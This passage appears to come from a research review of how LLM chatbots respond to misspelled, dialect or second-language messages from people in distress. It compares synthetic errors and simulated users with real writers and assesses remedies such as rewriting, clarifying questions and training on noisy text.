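The second test matters because a single typo can make a chatbot miss the most important fact. *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation* (2023) describes a patient who told a chatbot "My sleep quality is por." The chatbot didn't ask about the sleep problem, and ChatGPT left out poor sleep when the researchers had it list the patient's symptoms. A current model would be unlikely to misread "por", but it could still misread a misspelled drug name.

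MulTypo's preference for long words follows this rule:

chance of picking a word = √(its number of letters) ÷ sum of √(number of letters) over all words

In the clean message about the father, this gives each typo about a 4% chance of landing in "tablets". At the 10% rate the message gets three typos, so "tablets" has about a 12% chance of being misspelled. The real chance might be much higher for someone with limited literacy, who can probably spell "took" and "his" but may never have written the name of a medicine. It might be lower if people check the words they know are important.

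Programs that rewrite text to imitate second-language English are worst at preserving its meaning. This may be one reason GPT-5.2 lost about 15 points on rewritten exam questions, while GPT-4o lost only about one point on the prompts that Reusens and colleagues collected from real second-language writers.

Language models asked to make a text sound anxious sometimes also change its meaning. Llama 3 8B, for example, made a patient seem to doubt that a rash was a side effect. Having people check the results helps. For FABLE, Zhou and colleagues had people rate 100 of the rewritten prompts, and the average score for keeping the meaning was 4.13 out of 5. That average is good, but some prompts may still have lost an important detail.

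The last test is the hardest to pass because these methods start with a complete message. A program can misspell the phrase "by mistake", but it can't determine from the message that a frightened person would have forgotten to write the phrase.

### One message, two misleading experiments

Take the clean message about the father again. A program that imitates a beginner might produce this:

> My father take medicine two time. He feel not good, he speak slow. I call or I wait?

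The chatbot might now fail to send an ambulance, and that result would count as evidence that second-language English leads to worse advice. But the rewriting also removed the mention of the blood pressure tablets and turned "dizzy" into "not good", so a doctor would find the message harder to judge too. A real second-language speaker might know the word "dizzy", or look it up because it was their reason for writing, in which case the experiment would overstate the harm.

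A keyboard program set to 10% might produce this instead:

> My fathet took his blood pressure tablets twice this mornig by mistake. He is dizzy and his speech is slow. Shoudl I call an ambulance, or can I wait and watch him?

Any good chatbot will understand the message with synthetic typos, so the experiment would find that typos do no harm. The frightened woman's own message had just as many misspelled words, but it also left out important facts. If she got a worse reply, the missing facts would be the likely reason, and the experiment would have missed the problem.

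No single correction, such as halving every loss, works for all results with synthetic errors, because whether they overstate or understate the loss depends on what the program did to the content.

### Simulated users

Language models that play the user over a whole conversation are too helpful in practice, although they could in principle leave out facts and keep their turns short. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real conversations, 62 of them about mental health, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. The table shows the real users and five of the simulators, with error rates from an automatic grammar checker.

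| Who wrote the user's messages | Messages | Words in total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.0 | 150 | 9.2 |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.0 | 418 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3 | 309 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 659 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona | 7.0 | 2,102 | 6.5 |

Real users wrote about 21 words per message, while GPT-5.2 wrote about 300 when given a persona, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The simulated users also tended to reveal more about themselves and praise the chatbot more. With only a generic instruction to act as a human user, GPT-5.2 came close to the real error rate, but its conversations were more than four times as long, so a simulated user can make a realistic number of mistakes and still be unrealistic in other ways.

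This probably helps explain why simulated patients did better than people in the trial by Bean and colleagues. The simulated patients also behaved much more uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of urgency or all ten got it wrong. Their success at naming a condition had no relation to how well real people did with the same scenario and model, so a company that tested its chatbot this way could have improved it on scenarios other than the ones where real people most needed better help.

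UserLM comes closest to real users on most measures because its developers trained it on real messages from WildChat. This gives it an unfair advantage, since some of the 1,000 real conversations used for comparison came from the same collection. But it failed to reproduce how users' expressions of sadness varied by topic, which is a serious weakness in a stand-in for distressed people.

Developers now train models on conversations with simulated users, so the choice of simulator also affects the chatbots that people use. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small model with different simulators and had 283 people compare them. People preferred the copy trained with a role-playing model to the untrained original 51% of the time, no better than chance. The figure was 58% for the copy trained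 with a simulator that had learned from real messages.

The role-playing simulator had seemed to work during training because the model's scores with it rose, but the model had learned to do well with a cooperative, well-organised user. Suh and colleagues point out that real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Learning from real messages is a clear improvement, but WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations collected, and someone in a crisis may be less likely to agree.

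### How people without lawyers write

The same gap between tests and users exists in law. Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measure legal reasoning but not what they call lawyering. An expert has picked out the relevant facts, put them in order and removed everything else before the question reaches the model. The scores show how well a model could do for a lawyer, but they are weak evidence of how it would do for someone facing eviction without one.

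About three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. Besides leaving out facts, people without lawyers often rely on popular misconceptions about the law, and a model may accept a misconception and build its answer on it. A similar problem arises when a frightened user suggests the answer they hope for.

The argument is a convincing criticism of the benchmarks. Lou and Shin's own experiment is less useful because it makes the substitution they object to. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and either added random typos to every second, third or fourth word or surrounded the questions with descriptions of beautiful scenery. Three small OpenAI models generally got fewer questions right after these changes.

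Lou and Shin's exam questions differ from a real person's account of being evicted. They contain misspellings such as "Paiyng a remuneraton", but the facts remain complete and in order. Irrelevant scenery is also much easier to ignore than an irrelevant quarrel with the landlord. Lou and Shin acknowledge that the scenery is a best case and present the experiment as a starting point for discussion.

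They also suggest that the gap between users with and without lawyers could widen as models improve, because training models to reason better seems to make them less likely to flag missing information. The concern is plausible, but nobody has measured the gap over time.

A study they cite offers a better design. Toy-Cronin and colleagues (2022) gave the same facts to ordinary people and trained lawyers, and had each group write a claim through a mock online court. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written each claim, rated the ordinary people's claims lower on the whole, with exceptions in both groups. Because the claims contain real errors and omissions and the underlying facts are known, giving both sets to a chatbot would show how lay writing affects its answers.

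### Why researchers still use synthetic errors

Synthetic errors let researchers change the writing in a message while keeping the user's intention the same, which removes the confounding found in logs of real users. A program can also produce thousands of these messages in minutes, and researchers can repeat the test whenever a new model comes out.

Synthetic errors are well suited to narrow questions, such as whether a model can read misspelled words. For that purpose, it helps that they leave the facts intact. The results become a problem when researchers present them as an estimate of what happens to real users.

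Some methods make synthetic errors more realistic while keeping most of the experimenter's control over them. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) uses collections of real mistakes to estimate how common each type of error is, then generates errors at those rates. The real mistakes still need to come from the population being studied. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* notes that spelling mistakes may vary greatly between groups and periods, so errors from Wikipedia's editors may be a poor guide to those of a frightened teenager on a phone.

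Correcting the spelling in real posts, such as those from r/SuicideWatch, would also keep the comparison controlled. But this method can't measure the effect of facts the writer left out, because the person correcting the post doesn't know them.

The other main argument for synthetic errors is that they don't put anyone in danger. It would be wrong to assign suicidal people at random to a chatbot that might give worse answers. Sending old messages to a model is much safer, because the writer never sees the reply, but it raises questions of consent and privacy. People who post on a suicide forum are asking each other for help, and probably few of them expect their posts to be used as test data. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations, but someone who accepted the terms while calm may feel differently about sharing a message they later sent in a crisis.

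Removing names from messages may not protect the people who wrote them, since the details of a crisis can identify a person. Altering those details protects the writers better but may remove the features researchers want to study. Companies can analyse their logs without publishing messages, as Anthropic does, but then outside researchers can't check how the messages were written.

Invented messages also carry an ethical risk. Liu, Yun and colleagues warn that simulations can turn marginalised groups into caricatures. A language model told to write like a poorly educated person in despair will draw on whatever stereotypes it has learned. A chatbot improved using those messages might then respond better to the stereotype than to the people it was meant to help. Asking people who have been through a crisis to help write and check the test messages would reduce that risk without requiring anyone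 to take part while in danger.

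## Experiments that try to restore response quality

Researchers can also test why a message got a poor answer by repairing part of the message and checking whether the answer improves. If correcting the spelling restores the answer's quality, the misspellings probably caused the problem. Otherwise, missing facts or the model's inferences about the writer are more likely causes.

Researchers have tried four main remedies, none of them, it seems, with people in acute distress.

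| Remedy | Problem it could solve | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting or rewriting the message | Misread words, unclear requests | Synthetic errors and dialect; real messages from logs, without their writers |
| Asking a clarifying question | Missing facts | Real users in calm conditions |
| Training on noisy or dialect text | Unfamiliar spelling and grammar | Mostly synthetic errors and generated dialect; some real typos |
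| Telling the model to disregard style | Reactions to how the person writes | Synthetic dialect |

A better answer after the repair doesn't settle the cause, because some remedies improve every answer. It helps to apply the remedy to clean messages too and calculate:

specific benefit = improvement on altered messages − improvement on clean messages

In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (2025), Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues used a program to put questions about privacy policies into five dialects. GPT-4o-mini then translated each question into standard English, answered it in the role of a privacy expert, and checked the answer against the original question. Its average score on the dialect questions rose from 0.32 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect. But its score on questions already in standard English rose from 0.39 to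 0.60, so the dialect questions gained only about 0.05 more. Most of the improvement probably came from the expert role and the checking. The largest gap in scores between any two varieties of English still fell, from 0.093 to 0.025.

### Correcting the spelling

Spelling correction works well when spelling is the only problem. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) damaged instructions such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text" and had two small models correct the instructions before following them. They used software to search for the most harmful changes, so the losses before correction are larger than ordinary typing errors would cause.

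Misspellings lowered accuracy by 7.7% before correction and 1.5% after it. When the software replaced whole words, turning "Evaluate the sentiment" into "Estimating the emotion", the loss was 17.4% before correction and 12.5% after it. A misspelling like "clahsify" can be detected because it isn't a word, but "Estimating" is a real word, so nothing marks it as an error. This kind of correction would probably also miss the wrong words that autocorrect leaves in a message.

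A model trained specifically to correct instructions cut the loss from replaced words to 7.2%. Some of its training examples came from the same collection as the test instructions, so it may have learned their usual wording. That would not help it correct a frightened person's message, which has no usual wording.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried replacing important words with more predictable ones, but this worsened the loss from misspellings (11.0%). The most predictable word isn't always the one the writer meant, which matters if the word is a drug name.

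Larger models may not need a separate correction step for light errors. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports signs that a model infers the meaning of mildly garbled text before it reconstructs the clean version. If so, a corrector would add little and could introduce new errors.

### Rewriting the whole message

Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, tested rewriting on real messages from WildChat. They found replies that had left the user dissatisfied, had a model rewrite the message that led to each one, and generated a new reply. When GPT-4o was both rewriter and chatbot, GPT-4o as judge rated the new reply better than the old one about 80% of the time.

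This comparison probably overstates the benefit of rewriting, because it changed the chatbot as well as the message. The old replies came from the versions of ChatGPT in the logs. When Llama 3 8B both rewrote the messages and answered them, the new replies beat the old ones only 36% of the time. When GPT-4o answered Llama's rewrites, that rose to 59%. The old replies had also already disappointed someone, so a second attempt at the original message might have beaten them too. Sarkar and colleagues don't report having GPT-4o answer the original messages, which would have isolated the effect of the rewriting.

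The researchers checked whether the rewrites kept the user's intent. In their own ratings of 100 rewrites, 74 strongly preserved it, 21 somewhat preserved it, and 5 preserved it less well. Rewrites that only tidied the structure or shortened the message usually kept the intent. When a message contained explicit or inappropriate material, the rewriter often turned it into an acceptable request with a different meaning. Most of these messages were writing requests, but the rewriter might also change the meaning of a frank message about self-harm.

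### What a rewrite can remove

A rewrite can also keep the request and lose the sign of danger. Take another invented message:

> cant sleep agian. got no one to talk to n evryone wud be better off w out me tbh. how do i tell my boss im not comin in tmrw

A program that aims for a clear, concise request might produce this:

> I can't sleep and have no one to talk to. How do I tell my boss that I won't be in tomorrow?

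This rewrite keeps the question about the boss, so it would do well on a test of intent. But it leaves out the most important part of the message, that the writer thinks everyone would be better off without them. Goel and colleagues gave their models guidance to raise the level of concern when someone feels both alone and like a burden, but not for feeling alone by itself. A chatbot following that guidance could answer the rewritten message with advice about the boss and never mention suicide.

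The number of cues may also matter for models without such guidance. In the role-played conversations that Judd and colleagues studied, the odds that the model acknowledged the risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns, as clients disclosed more risk factors and the conversations grew longer.

Correcting only the spelling would have kept the sentence about others being better off without the writer. A system that rewrites more heavily could pass both versions to the chatbot, or check whether each rewrite has dropped signs of danger. *VEILED-SH* (2026), which rewrites posts about distress and self-harm in different voices, includes a similar yes-or-no check that fails a rewrite if it plays down a crisis or turns vague distress into acute risk. Sarkar and colleagues rated intent and the plausibility of the rewriter's assumptions, but neither rating would necessarily catch the missing sentence.

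Correcting a dialect to the standard language can harm its speakers even when the meaning survives. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful, and describes translating their questions into standard English as erasing the dialect. Fixing only the spelling may not help them. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared dialect with standard German in which a program had altered about half the words. The large models showed more bias against the dialect than against the altered text on every trait except friendliness. A spellchecker would leave that bias in place, and removing what triggers it would mean replacing the dialect itself.

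### Asking the user

Correcting a message cannot restore a fact that the writer left out. Sarkar and colleagues checked 100 conversations and found that the rewriter had made assumptions in 74 of them. They suggest that early in a conversation a model should ask a question instead of guessing.

Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, tested this with 130 American adults who had health questions of their own. Each person used, in random order, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of it that the researchers had trained to ask for relevant details. The trained version asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary version.

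Participants found the questioning chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference for which one to use in future. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns with it and 3.3 with the other chatbot. Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction rather than accuracy, so it's unclear from the study whether missing facts had been making the answers worse. They also excluded mental health questions, and the questioning chatbot had a different screen layout, which may explain some of its better ratings.

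In their earlier, smaller studies, all ten participants answered the chatbot's questions when it asked only questions for the first few turns, but only one in ten did when the questions came within or after long answers. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions". Someone who is panicking seems even more likely to miss them.

Asking questions first can delay urgent advice in an emergency. If a chatbot asks the woman whether her father's double dose was an accident before it mentions an ambulance, the delay could do more harm than her spelling errors would. The final version of Sayres and colleagues' chatbot avoided this problem by showing its best answer so far next to its questions. It could have told her to call an ambulance immediately and then asked about the dose.

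Each question also requires another message from someone who may find writing difficult. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens argue in *Lost in Translation* that having to spend extra turns repairing a poor first answer is itself an unfair burden on second-language writers.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious drawback in *Is That Clear?* They asked 180 native English speakers to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before receiving a recommendation. Some recommendations broke a requirement that participants could see.

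People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of the wrong ones, especially when the mistake was on the topic of a question. For example, someone might say they would rather have the lock installed for them, then accept a recommendation that includes installation but misses the one-week deadline. Similarly, a frightened person who has just answered a question about the tablets might be less likely to notice bad advice about them.

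### Training on noisy or dialect text

Developers can instead train the model on messy writing, which requires no extra effort from the user. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained models on about 123,000 examples, varying the share of damaged instructions from 0% to 100%. The damage included misspelled, missing, shuffled and replaced words, usually affecting a quarter of each instruction.

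Training on noisy instructions produced small gains. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5 7B scored 54.9% before this training when every test instruction was damaged. It scored 50.6% after training on clean instructions and 54.8% after training in which half the instructions were noisy. The noisy examples seem to have prevented the harm from clean training rather than made the model better at reading damaged text. On MMLU, training on noisy instructions made a difference of only about 0.3 points.

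Alajrami and colleagues paired each damaged instruction with the original answer, even when words were missing. A model trained this way could also learn to guess what a person left out when it should ask.

*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) reports that training an older model, BLOOM, on noisy text narrowed the gap between its scores on clean text and on text with real typos. But part of the gap closed because the model got worse on clean text, which doesn't help people who make typos.

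Training on dialect has produced much larger gains, but on narrower tests. In *DialectLLM* (2026), two small models trained on generated dialogues went from about 30% to 90% accuracy on a benchmark built from the same kind of dialogues. They learned the patterns in that data, but it is unclear whether they would give better advice to someone describing chest pain in dialect.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes activation steering, a method that needs no retraining. The researchers measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between thousands of tweets in African American English and standard English versions of the same tweets. They added that difference at four layers while the model was running. When a text began in dialect, this made six open models 18 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose a continuation in dialect. Ordinary fine-tuning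 increased the likelihood by 6 to 12 points.

This experiment measured which wording the models preferred, not whether they gave good answers. Its sentiment results are more relevant to people in distress, because detecting distress may depend on judging a message's mood. Llama 3.1 70B assigned the same sentiment to the dialect and standard versions of a tweet only 51% of the time. Steering raised this to 65%, which is still a poor basis for deciding whether someone is upset. Steering could also make a chatbot reply in dialect to people who don't want that, and the paper cites research in which Black users wanted to make that choice themselves.

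### Telling the model to disregard style

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* includes one stating that the same meaning can be expressed in different dialects, followed by "Do not let dialect influence your evaluation."

In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a similar approach helps. They used a language model to convert MMLU exam questions into African American English, then tried several instructions on GPT-4 Turbo.

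| Instruction | Standard English (%) | African American English (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 71.8 | 10.7 |
| Recognise the dialect | 81.7 | 74.8 | 6.9 |
| Answer as an expert teacher | 83.8 | 75.9 | 7.9 |
| Several instructions combined | 83.6 | 78.8 | 4.8 |

The combined instructions had a specific benefit of 5.9 points, more than half of the original gap. Many of the questions the model had been getting wrong must therefore have contained enough information for it to answer them. The result doesn't show whether the instructions countered a stereotype or made the model read unfamiliar grammar more carefully. The expert-teacher instruction, which isn't about dialect, raised the dialect score by 4.1 points.

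Some of the remaining gap may come from the conversion. When Zhou, Wan and colleagues converted the questions back into standard English, 93.7% kept their meaning, so a few may have lost a detail needed for a correct answer.

Treating everyone's writing alike can also remove helpful adaptations. GPT-4's explanations were easier to read when the question was in dialect, scoring 48.5 on a readability scale compared with 40.5 for standard English. An instruction about readability reduced that gap from 8.0 points to 2.7, but it made the explanations harder to read for both groups, and the score for dialect questions fell to 41.2. Oversimplified explanations can be condescending, but someone who is frightened or has limited literacy may need a simpler explanation.

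Telling a model to ignore tone is riskier, because panic may be the only sign that the writer needs urgent help. But it might have helped GPT-4o, which judged patients' need for care less accurately when a few hedges made them sound unsure. Repeating that experiment with that instruction added to the prompt would be easy, but nobody seems to have published a result.
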